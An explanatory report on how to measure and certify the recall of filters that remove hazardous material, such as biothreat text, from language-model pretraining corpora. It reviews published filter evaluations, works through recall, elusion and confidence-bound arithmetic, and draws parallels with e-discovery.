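# Certifying the recall of filters that remove harmful content from training data

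## What a training-data filter is and what its recall measures

A large language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer assembles a corpus, typically hundreds of millions of documents or more, most of them web pages. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and after every batch the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the correct tokens more likely. The model learns facts this way, including anything dangerous in the corpus, such as information useful for making biological weapons. A training-data filter is a program that removes text containing such information before pretraining starts. Its recall is the share of the unwanted documents that it removes. A recall certificate is a statement that recall is at least a given figure, at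 a given level of statistical confidence.

### Why remove text before training

Developers can also intervene later. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, divides control of a model into choosing the pretraining data, post-training (tuning the base model to follow instructions and preferences) and applying guardrails while people use it. The main argument for filtering the data is that the later measures are weak. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out that unlearning, the attempt to erase knowledge from a trained model, often leaves some of it behind or damages other abilities. In their experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, filtering lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives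 25%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and fine-tune them (train them further) on text of their choosing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tamper-resistance techniques fail within several hundred fine-tuning steps. The paper's own models, pretrained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also consider filtering the safer option while robust post-training safeguards are lacking.

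Other results are less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences, then restored the lost performance with about $80 of computing time. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a general corpus. After fine-tuning on about 120,000 tokens of medical papers, their 521-million-parameter model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one, though its deficit on medical questions had not shrunk by that point. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user gives it.

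Even so, developers rely on filtering. Some have cited it to justify releasing model weights openly, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Anyone asked to accept that justification has reason to ask how much of the harmful content the filter caught.

### Scores, thresholds and two piles

In the simplest design, the one Chen and colleagues used, a classifier gives every document a score for harmfulness and the developer removes all documents that reach a chosen value, the score threshold. The removed pile holds what the filter took out. The kept pile is what the model trains on. (Rathi and Radford hide single tokens instead of whole documents; the arithmetic below counts documents.)

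Scoring hundreds of millions of documents with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute, so some pipelines run a simpler test first. O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and sent only documents with at least two of them to the classifier. About 92% of their pretraining documents fell short of that threshold and were kept without being classified. A target document that used none of the listed terms would also be kept, however good the classifier was. The recall that matters is therefore the recall of the whole pipeline. If a blocklist sends 97% of the target documents to the classifier and the classifier catches 98% of those, the pipeline catches about 95%, and a developer who reported 98% would overstate its recall.

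### The four outcomes

Suppose a corpus contains 400 million documents, close to the 410 million in the pretraining corpus of *Deep Ignorance*. Suppose also that 400,000 of its documents are target material, meaning content that the filter should remove according to a written definition, and that the filter removes 4 million documents. Each document is either target material or not, and either removed or kept, which gives four cells.

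| | Target material | Other material | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed pile | 380,000 (true positives) | 3,620,000 (false positives) | 4,000,000 |
| Kept pile | 20,000 (false negatives, or misses) | 395,980,000 (true negatives) | 396,000,000 |
| Whole corpus | 400,000 | 399,600,000 | 400,000,000 |

Four ratios come out of this table:

- **Recall** is the share of all target documents that the filter removed: 380,000 / 400,000 = 95%.
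- **Precision** is the share of the removed pile that is target material: 380,000 / 4,000,000 = 9.5%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of a set of documents that is target material. For the whole corpus it is 400,000 / 400,000,000, or 1 in 1,000.
- **Elusion** is the prevalence in the kept pile: 20,000 / 396,000,000, or 1 in 19,800.

Filling in the table requires knowing the right answer for each document. In practice, a reference label, usually an expert's judgement, has to stand in for that answer. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, call the idea that every document either is or is not relevant a "convenient fiction", and experts disagree about how to label real documents.

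The filter's precision is only 9.5%, mostly because target documents are rare. The filter wrongly removes just 0.9% of harmless documents, but there are 999 harmless documents for every target document, so it removes more than nine harmless documents for each harmful one. The developer loses 3.6 million documents of training text, under 1% of the corpus.

Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. Glarou and Jaggi report results for one medical classifier at several thresholds. A strict threshold, which they chose for precision, produced a set that was 94% medical but contained only 51% of the medical documents. The threshold with the best F1 score (an average of precision and recall that leans towards the lower of the two) would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. For the filter itself they chose a much looser threshold, which removed 99% of the medical documents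 at a precision of 45%. Software that tunes a classifier for F1 by default can therefore make a safety filter miss far more documents than its developer would want.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because it only requires reading a sample of the documents the filter flagged and counting how many are harmful. This sample does not show how many harmful documents the filter missed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier that marks harmful documents for special treatment in training. In an audit of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, only 2.7% were actually severe and 61% were benign. Because the audit covered only flagged documents, the paper concludes that it establishes low precision but does not measure false negatives.

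### Why a clean kept pile proves little

A developer might instead inspect the kept pile and report what share of it is harmless. In the invented corpus that share is 99.995%, but the figure is not conclusive on its own. It needs to be compared with the share for a worse filter that also removes 4 million documents but catches only half of the target material, and with the share when there is no filter at all.

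| | Recall | Misses | Elusion | Harmless share of the kept pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that catches 95% | 95% | 20,000 | 1 in 19,800 | 99.995% |
| Filter that catches half | 50% | 200,000 | 1 in 1,980 | 99.95% |
| No filter | 0% | 400,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The last column hardly changes as recall falls from 95% to zero. An auditor who read 1,000 random documents from the second filter's kept pile would more often than not find no target documents, and might well be satisfied with the filter.

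Low elusion is even more misleading when the target material is rarer. If the corpus held 40,000 target documents instead of 400,000, a filter with 50% recall would leave 20,000 misses among 396 million documents. Its elusion would be 1 in 19,800, the same as the good filter's.

Overall accuracy, the share of documents that end up in the right pile, is an even worse guide. The good filter is 99.1% accurate, but removing nothing is 99.9% accurate because it produces no false positives. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, make the same argument about searches in lawsuits. Where 1% of a collection is relevant, a "vacuous" search that finds nothing has 99% accuracy and 1% elusion. Measuring recall requires evidence from both piles. Multiplying elusion by the size of the kept pile gives the number of misses, which can then be compared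 with the number of target documents in the removed pile.

### From an estimate to a certificate

Nobody can read 400 million documents to fill in the table, so any recall figure for a real filter is an estimate from a sample. The estimate alone doesn't show how far off it might be. Suppose an evaluator could draw target documents at random and check whether the filter removed each one. If it removed 19 of 20, the estimate is 95%. Removing 950 of 1,000 gives the same estimate, but the larger sample is much stronger evidence that the true recall is close to 95%.

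A lower confidence bound on recall is a figure that the evaluator computes from the sample by a method that lands at or below the true recall in at least, say, 95% of samples. For the same observed recall, a larger sample gives a higher bound. If the filter catches 19 of 20 sampled harmful documents, an exact binomial calculation puts the bound at 78%; for 95 of 100 it is just under 90%, and for 950 of 1,000 about 94%. The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is over repeated sampling, so an unlucky sample can still yield a bound that is too high. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) makes a similar distinction in document review between heuristic rules, which rely on general patterns in how searches go, and certification rules, which use a random sample to back a formal guarantee.

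The certificate gives such a bound for a particular corpus, filter and definition of harmful content. New documents can contain kinds of target text that the classifier handles badly, and raising the filter's threshold makes it miss more. The definition is the easiest of the three to overlook. "Harmful" covers very different things, so two developers could each report 95% recall for harmful content and have removed almost none of the same kinds of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for unnecessary personal data and sexual or otherwise unsafe-for-work content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future training runs. OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

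### What litigation has to do with it

Lawyers have argued over these ratios for more than a decade. In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and searching email, text messages and other digital files for them is called electronic discovery, or e-discovery. Grossman and Cormack note in their 2020 chapter that it is typically not feasible to review every email of one individual, let alone those of an organisation's key people. Searchers are also poor judges of how much they have found. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, described in the same chapter, lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches on documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. They had found 20% on average. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they saw was relevant. Litigants have since turned to technology-assisted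 review, in which a classifier trained on reviewers' decisions picks or ranks the documents, and courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved its use. Much of the field's shared vocabulary comes from *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013), whose definitions judges have used in their opinions.

The roles in a litigation search carry over to filtering almost one for one. The documents that a litigant hands over, or "produces", correspond to the removed documents, and the unproduced remainder, which lawyers call the null set, corresponds to the kept documents. A litigant gives the found documents to an opponent while a developer withholds them from a model, but the arithmetic is the same. In both settings, the party that runs the search also reports how well it went.

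| E-discovery | Training-data filtering |
|---|---|
| Document collection | Corpus |
| Request for production | Written definition of target material |
| Relevant ("responsive") document | Target document |
| Documents produced | Removed pile |
| Null set | Kept pile |
| Requesting party | Outside evaluator |

In court, however, the standard of success is reasonable effort. The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure refer to a "reasonable inquiry" and balance the burden of further searching against what it would probably turn up, so a litigant can stop before finding every relevant document. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may need an absolute limit on how much harmful content remains, regardless of the effort spent removing it.

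Some experimental evidence suggests that even a few misses can matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 64 million parameters, on children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering out the Spanish but deliberately letting varying amounts through. The models' error on Spanish text dropped quickly when even a few Spanish samples got past the filter. This suggests that the tolerable number of misses for a real filter could be low, but it doesn't establish that number, because a language is a much broader target than weapons knowledge and the models were tiny by current standards. Recall is a proportion, so converting a limit on misses into a required recall also takes a count of the harmful documents in the corpus. If a safety case allowed 5,000 misses, the invented corpus would need a recall of 98.75%, and a corpus ten times as large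 with the same prevalence would need 99.875%.

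## What developers have published about how much their filters catch

A required recall of 98.75% or 99.875% is only useful if someone can measure recall that precisely on the corpus the model will train on. Several developers have published figures in or near that range, but most come from test sets that leave out the documents a filter is most likely to miss. A figure therefore means little without a description of the documents used to measure it.

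### Papers that resemble the blocklist's source

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter in unusual detail, which makes their figures easy to check. The filter targeted text on the topics of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The test's makers had also released two sets of scientific papers, 24,453 on its topics and 66,360 on general biology.

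To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the on-topic papers to Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and asked it for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that appeared too often in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "phlebovirus", "siderophore metabolism" and "dulbecco's modified eagle medium".

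The developers held back 2,444 on-topic papers for the test. Because a web corpus also contains news articles, lectures and exam questions, they had a smaller Llama model rewrite the papers in those forms, which added 7,338 documents. The blocklist flagged 98.02% of the resulting 9,782 documents.

This is a sound test of whether the list works on unseen papers of the same kind. The researchers kept all versions of a paper on the same side of the split, so no test document was a rewrite of a paper used to build the list. But the test papers come from the same collection as the papers used to build the list, and they share its vocabulary. The rewrites probably keep much of that vocabulary, since an exam about a virology paper still has to name the virus and the assay. Papers are also long, so they have far more chances to use two listed terms than a 200-word forum post that describes a procedure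 in lay language. The 98.02% figure doesn't measure how well the list catches documents like that, and nobody has measured what share of the target material in the corpus they make up.

The paper also reports a recall of 98.21% on a test set that includes real web documents, which sounds like an answer to this objection. However, the web documents came from a batch of about 75,000 that the blocklist had already flagged. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the batch, and 1,027 documents that it judged to be on topic went into the test set. The blocklist could not miss any of them. Counting all 1,027 as caught reproduces the published figure:

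(0.9802 × 9,782 + 1,027) / 10,809 = 98.21%

The published precision fits the same explanation. Precision was 58.28% on the papers and rewrites alone, which implies about 6,860 false positives. The web part of the test set also contains 6,637 off-topic documents. If the blocklist flagged all of those too, precision would fall to 44.02%, which is the figure in the paper.

Documents chosen this way can only raise the recall figure. With 100,000 of them instead of 1,027, the same blocklist would have scored 99.8%. They are the right material for training and testing the pipeline's second stage, which receives only documents that the blocklist has flagged, but they can't be used to evaluate the blocklist itself.

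The same labels do allow an estimate of how many on-topic documents the blocklist caught, which is one of the two numbers needed to calculate recall. Llama judged 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web documents, or 11.4%, to be on topic. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the roughly 410 million documents in the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million. If the labelled batch is typical of those, the blocklist caught about 3.9 million on-topic documents. The second number is how many of the 375 million documents it let through are on topic. The test-set figures are compatible with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would put the blocklist's recall at 99%, but also with 1 in 1,000 (91% recall) and 1 in 100 (51% recall).

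For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a text classifier, on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. This very low threshold fits their stated wish to err towards removing too much. They report the volume it removed rather than its recall. It removed about 5% of the data for the final phase of pretraining, where a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. For some models, they skipped the classifier and removed everything that the blocklist flagged. With or without the second stage, the pipeline's recall can't exceed the blocklist's.

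### Documents written for the test

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. For harmful ones, a "helpful-only" version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests answered questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio.

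They tried six classification methods. The one that used the least compute searched documents for names from a list of dangerous items. Another compared how well two models predicted a document, one of which had specialised in harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the small model instead.

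An F1 score alone gives only a range for recall. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Since precision can't exceed 1, an F1 of 0.94 means that recall is between 0.94 / (2 − 0.94), or 88.7%, and 100%. In the invented corpus, which has 400,000 target documents, a filter with that score could miss anywhere from none to about 45,000 of them.

The test documents are a bigger problem than the choice of score. Each was a language model's answer to an exam question, whereas a harmful passage on the web may be in the middle of a long discussion thread or a badly scanned manual. For the best performer, nearly the same model wrote and judged the harmful documents. The researchers also read samples of real documents that the classifier had flagged, and found that they matched the intended target. This is evidence of good precision, but any harmful documents the classifier missed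 would not be in those samples.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on data from three filters: the small classifier alone, the small classifier alongside the list of names, and a two-step filter that added the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two-step filter slightly raised performance on questions about weapons compared with no filtering, even though it included the classifier with the best test scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones used in the test (distribution shift), and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt. Some of the rise may be noise, but both of the other filters did better, so the ranking on synthetic documents was a poor guide to performance on the corpus.

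They chose to use only the small classifier. Filtering with it lowered the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing one third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing.

A model can get some of these questions right from ordinary science or from the way the options are written, so the result doesn't show that the filter missed the other two thirds of the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Even after they removed the questions that were easiest to guess, the result depended on the format. When their blocklist-filtered model saw all four options, it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance (35.4% against 43.0%). When they instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, it kept none (24.4% against 36.3%). The training data, and therefore the harmful text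 the filter had missed, was the same in both tests. A drop in such a score is evidence that the filter removed something relevant, but it can't be converted into a recall figure.

### Web pages labelled by other models

Testing on real web pages avoids the artificial documents, but a person or a program has to label the pages. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, describe HarmFormer, a small classifier from Microsoft that covers hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. They report that it catches 81% of toxic pages, a figure that depends on three layers of labelling.

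HarmFormer's developers began with a million random pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni with a deliberately broad prompt to flag about 50,000 of them as possibly harmful. From those, plus some unrelated pages for variety, they assembled 491 pages for two experts to label. They then wrote a stricter prompt, which found 79% of the pages the experts considered toxic. They used the strict prompt to label three million more pages, and trained and tested HarmFormer on a selection of those. The 81% is the share of pages labelled toxic by the strict prompt that HarmFormer also found.

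HarmFormer learned to imitate the strict prompt, so it probably misses most of what the prompt misses. If it misses all of it, it catches only about 0.79 × 0.81 = 64% of what the experts would call toxic. Even 64% may be too high, because the experts' pages came mainly from the 50,000 that the broad prompt had flagged. The evidence that the broad prompt missed little is that it caught all of the roughly 200 pages that the team had found by typing the harmful topics into search engines, but pages found that way are usually obvious examples. The original million pages were a random sample, so expert labels for some of the 950,000 unflagged pages would have let the team estimate how much the broad prompt missed.

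HarmFormer's recall also differed widely between kinds of harm, which the overall figure doesn't show. It was 88% for sexual content and for self-harm, but 44% for hate and violence. The strict prompt's recall depended on the text and the model. It was 91% on a public set of short texts from OpenAI and 79% on web pages, but fell to 55% on the web pages when the team ran the same prompt on Google's Gemini 2 Flash.

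Two research projects that used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge tested their classifiers on documents from the corpus they trained on, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the classifier for single tokens has an F1 score of 0.894. Its reference labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into separate features, which another model then describes in words. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or activated one and stood next to a medical token. Rathi and Radford call these labels noisy in systematic ways and don't want a classifier to match them perfectly. That makes sense for training, but with noisy labels even a perfect score would not establish perfect recall. They report an F1 of 0.941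 for a classifier of whole documents, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. They set both thresholds to maximise F1, which gives recall no priority over precision.

Glarou and Jaggi come closest to measuring recall on the corpus itself. They drew 50,000 FineWeb-Edu documents at random and had Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, label each one by majority vote over five attempts. They trained a classifier on some of these documents and kept others for testing. On the test set, they found that the filter removes 99% of medical documents. Because this set includes documents the filter would keep as well as documents it would remove, the test could detect medical documents that the filter missed.

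The 99% figure still doesn't certify the filter's recall. Glarou and Jaggi give neither the size of the test set nor a confidence interval, so a reader can't compute a lower bound. The figure is also measured against Qwen's labels, which had an F1 of 0.89 when compared with the researchers' own labels for 300 documents. A medical document that both Qwen and the filter fail to flag isn't counted as a miss.

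Their method also benefits from the abundance of medical text. The filter removes 20% of the corpus's tokens at a precision of 45%, so about 9% of the corpus is medical, assuming that medical documents are of average length. A random sample of 50,000 documents would then contain about 4,500 medical ones. A sample of the same size from the invented corpus would contain about 50 target documents to split between training and testing.

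Glarou and Jaggi also acknowledge a weakness in how they tested the finished models. The classifier that chose what to remove from the training data also sorted the held-out FineWeb-Edu documents into medical and general ones. If it fails to recognise some kind of medical text, that text stays in the training data but is missing from the medical part of the test, so the model can learn it without this showing up in the results. They write that the evaluation "may share blind spots with training-data selection". They also tested on PubMed papers and medical exams, which don't depend on the classifier, but they say this extra coverage is not exhaustive.

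### System cards and technical reports

The filters above come from research papers and a research blog. The system cards and technical reports that developers publish about their released models contain less evidence. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues listed documents from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. They wrote that none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how much it had filtered, what method it had used, or how it had evaluated the result.

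A more recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the company Reflection published with an open-weight model of 501 billion parameters. Its one-paragraph section on safety filtering gives no recall figure for the filters on sexual content and personal data. The report does give figures for refusals, with Beam refusing or redirecting 88.9% of harmful requests and complying with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over categories of harm and turns of conversation.

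This difference probably exists because refusals are easier to measure than recall. A developer can measure refusals with a few thousand prompts and a way to grade the answers, but measuring recall requires searching for rare harmful documents among hundreds of millions that its own filter judged harmless. In an open-weight model, however, the effects of filtering are harder to undo than refusals.

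### An outside check: LAION-5B

Outsiders can look for misses when the data are public. O'Brien and colleagues cite several audits, including one of LAION-5B by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images that the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION had run a classifier for unsafe images over the collection and published the scores with it. In December 2023 Thiel reported that the links still led to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations.

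Matching against such lists finds only images that someone has already identified. The 2,236 links are therefore a minimum for the original dataset, and the clean-up's recall on unlisted images is unknown. Even this partial check was possible only because LAION had published its data. Most developers of large language models keep their corpora private, so outsiders must rely on the tests those developers publish to learn what the filters missed.

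### The published figures side by side

The last column asks whether the test included a random sample of the documents that the filter would keep.

| Filter | Documents in the test | Reported figure | Kept pile randomly sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues | Held-back papers and rewrites of them | Recall 98.02% | No |
| The same blocklist | The same documents, plus web documents it had already flagged | Recall 98.21% | No |
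| Fine-tuned classifier, Chen and colleagues | Exam answers written by a language model | F1 0.94 | No |
| HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues | Web pages with labels from a prompted model, selected by source and topic | Recall 81% | No |
| Token classifier, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | FineWeb-Edu tokens with labels from a sparse autoencoder | F1 0.894 | Not stated |
| Document classifier, same paper | FineWeb-Edu documents with labels from Claude Sonnet 4 | F1 0.941 | Not stated |
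| Medical filter, Glarou and Jaggi | Part of a random sample of 50,000 FineWeb-Edu documents, with labels from Qwen | Recall 99% | Yes, within a sample of the whole corpus |
| Filters for sexual content and personal data, *Beam Model Technical Report* | None described | None | No test described |

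## Deciding what counts as a miss and how many are tolerable

Random sampling would correct the main weakness of the published tests, but two evaluators with the same sample could still get different figures if they counted different things. Before sampling, the developer has to decide which text is target material, whether to count documents or tokens, and which version of the corpus the figure describes. Deciding how many misses a model can tolerate is harder. The relevant experiments have given conflicting results on whether the number of misses matters or their share of the training data.

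### The written definition

Keyword rules are the easiest definitions to apply. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an experiment on removing knowledge from a model trained on stories, in which a story was target material if it contained "forest", "tree" or "woodland". This rule leaves no room to dispute a label, but it doesn't count a story about oaks and pines as target material if the story uses none of the three words, even if a model might learn about forests from it.

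A definition by subject matter is closer to what a developer cares about, but it has borderline cases. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* targets medical text while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. Its sample documents include a news item about leishmaniasis in Syria and an article on hydroponic farming that mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing. O'Brien and colleagues avoided drawing such a line for weapons-related biology by adopting WMDP-Bio's topics. They note that setting boundaries for a deployed model usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit.

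A filter will probably do worst on borderline documents, so whether they count as target material can change its recall by several percentage points. Suppose the invented corpus also held 30,000 borderline documents and the filter removed half of them. Recall would be 395,000 / 430,000 = 91.9% with them included, compared with 95% without them.

Widening the definition can also raise recall without removing any additional dangerous text. Suppose the developer added 400,000 general virology articles to the target material, and the filter was already removing 398,000 of them. Recall would rise to 778,000 / 800,000 = 97.25%, but all 20,000 original misses would still be in the corpus. Reporting recall separately for each subject would reveal this.

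Two reasonable definitions of what to remove can give the same filter very different recall. For their protein models, Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins. The broadest held all viral proteins and their close relatives, and narrower ones held proteins from viruses that infect humans, from pathogens of concern, and from influenza A. A filter that removes exactly the proteins from human-infecting viruses has 100% recall under that definition, but only about 2.4% under the broadest, because the broadest set is 42 times as large.

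Even a precise definition only approximates what the developer wants to remove, which is text that makes the model more capable of something dangerous. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for medical knowledge and may miss some influential text because its influence is harder to trace.

### Documents, passages and tokens

Counting documents is natural when the filter removes whole documents, but the count can overlook dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Shilov and colleagues found an example of this in English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with a single topic, then trained one model without the biology articles and another without the biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles. Both filters removed every article labelled as biology, so both had perfect recall by document count. The second model was still worse at predicting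 biology text, presumably because articles on the other three topics had taught the first model some biology.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering out whole documents with hiding individual tokens. Their 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on document-filtered text did as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they hid individual medical tokens instead, the model only matched an unfiltered one trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Part of the gap may come from where they set the two score thresholds, but it fits the idea that document filtering leaves a lot of medical text in the documents it keeps. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted it.

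Labeling individual tokens is laborious for human experts, who would have to decide whether "insert" is medical in "insert the catheter". Passages of a few hundred words are a workable compromise because they are short enough to judge, and one harmful paragraph doesn't require labeling a whole book as harmful.

The choice of unit also determines how much a long document counts, and a similar choice determines how much copies count. In every row below, the filter removes 380,000 of 400,000 target documents, so its recall by document is 95%. Each document has 1,000 tokens and no copies unless otherwise noted.

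| Variation on the invented corpus | What the evaluator counts | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The misses are short posts of 200 tokens | Tokens | 99.0% |
| 100 of the misses are manuals of 200,000 tokens | Tokens | 90.5% |
| The removed pile holds 200 pages with 1,000 copies each | Distinct pages | 90.0% |
| The kept pile holds 10 target pages with 1,000 copies each | Distinct pages | 97.4% |

Counting each distinct page once is a better test of the classifier, because the classifier gives identical text identical scores and extra copies add no information about its abilities. But the model trains on every copy, so counting them all better indicates what it will learn.

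### Severity

Missing a detailed protocol is worse than missing a newspaper article about the same pathogen. Reporting recall separately for severe documents shows this kind of failure more clearly than giving them extra weight in a single figure. Suppose 1,000 of the 400,000 target documents are severe and the filter catches 800 of them, while its overall recall stays at 95%. If each severe document counts as much as 100 others, weighted recall is 92%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the filter misses one severe document in five. Separate reporting also avoids an argument about whether the weight should be 100 or 1,000.

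Some evidence suggests that how often a type of harmful content appears in training data is a bad guide to its effect on the model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe images. In their original collection, weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images but accounted for only 0.8 points of a 4.1-point rise in unsafe outputs, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. No comparable measurements exist for different kinds of weapons-related text, so any weights given to them rest on expert judgement.

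### Which corpus and which stages of training

Developers often train in several stages on different data. O'Brien and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialised material. Their blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. A certificate for the first stage alone would cover 500 of the 550 billion tokens but leave out the stage with more specialised text.

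The training data can also differ from the kept pile. To keep the amount of scientific text steady, O'Brien and colleagues refilled the second stage for one of their filters with documents that the blocklist flagged and the classifier then approved. Any target document that the classifier wrongly approved could enter the training data this way. They also trained on slightly more than one pass of the filtered data, to match the number of tokens the unfiltered model received, so some misses would have appeared twice.

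The evaluator should sample from the final training mixture and weight each document by how many times the model will train on it. Data for later fine-tuning needs a separate check.

### A recall target or a limit on misses

After making these choices, a developer can set a requirement in at least three ways: a minimum recall, a maximum number of misses, or a maximum elusion, which is the share of kept documents that are target material. Requirements that are equivalent for one corpus stop being equivalent when the corpus changes. The larger corpora below have the same prevalence as the invented one, and the filter removes 1% of all documents in every row.

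| Corpus | Target documents | Recall | Misses | Elusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 400,000 | 95% | 20,000 | 1 in 19,800 |
| 4 billion | 4,000,000 | 95% | 200,000 | 1 in 19,800 |
| 4 billion | 4,000,000 | 99.5% | 20,000 | 1 in 198,000 |
| 400 million | 40,000 | 95% | 2,000 | 1 in 198,000 |

The first two rows are equally good under a recall target, although the second leaves ten times as many dangerous documents in the training data. The last row is no better than the first by that standard, although the model would train on a tenth as much target material.

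Recall is still useful for comparing filters, since it doesn't depend on how much target material the corpus contains. But the risk depends on what the model trains on, so a safety requirement should limit the number of misses, their share of the kept pile, or both. These limits are also simpler to check, because they require sampling only the kept pile. Choosing between a limit on the number and a limit on the share requires knowing whether more harmless text dilutes the effect of the misses.

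### Evidence that the share matters

Friedrich and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, though for images. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator on collections of about 8 million images, varying the share that a safety classifier had judged unsafe. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were meant to elicit unsafe images. The last column of the table below gives the approximate recall of a filter that would reduce the unsafe share from 9.6% to the share in that row.

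| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Equivalent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 88% |
| 0% | 16.6% | 100% |

On this curve, catching half of the unsafe images achieves only 0.9 points of a possible 9.8-point reduction. Catching the last 12% accounts for 4 points. The conversion is rough, because the researchers reached the two highest shares by adding duplicates and evened out the categories in the process. Still, nothing in the results suggests that any share above zero is harmless.

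To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million. The model's outputs were unsafe 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% when those images were among 8 million. Taken alone, this result favours a limit on elusion over a limit on the number of misses.

However, all these models trained for the same number of steps, or 25.6 million image presentations. Each image came up about 26 times in the small collection and about 3 times in the large one, so the model trained on the small collection received about eight times as many presentations of unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues tested whether these extra presentations explained the result by training a model with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling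 the share of unsafe images to 1.2% added 1.6 points. This comparison is the most relevant to language models, which usually go through most of their corpus about once and train for longer when the corpus is larger. It supports dilution, but it rests on one extended run.

The experiment also shows that perfect recall would not bring unsafe outputs to zero. Even when the model was trained on no flagged images, 16.6% of its outputs were unsafe. When the researchers discarded every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, the figure fell only to 13.6%. They attribute most of the remainder to the model composing unsafe pictures from harmless parts. Nearly all the unsafe outputs came from the adversarial prompts, and on ordinary prompts about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe.

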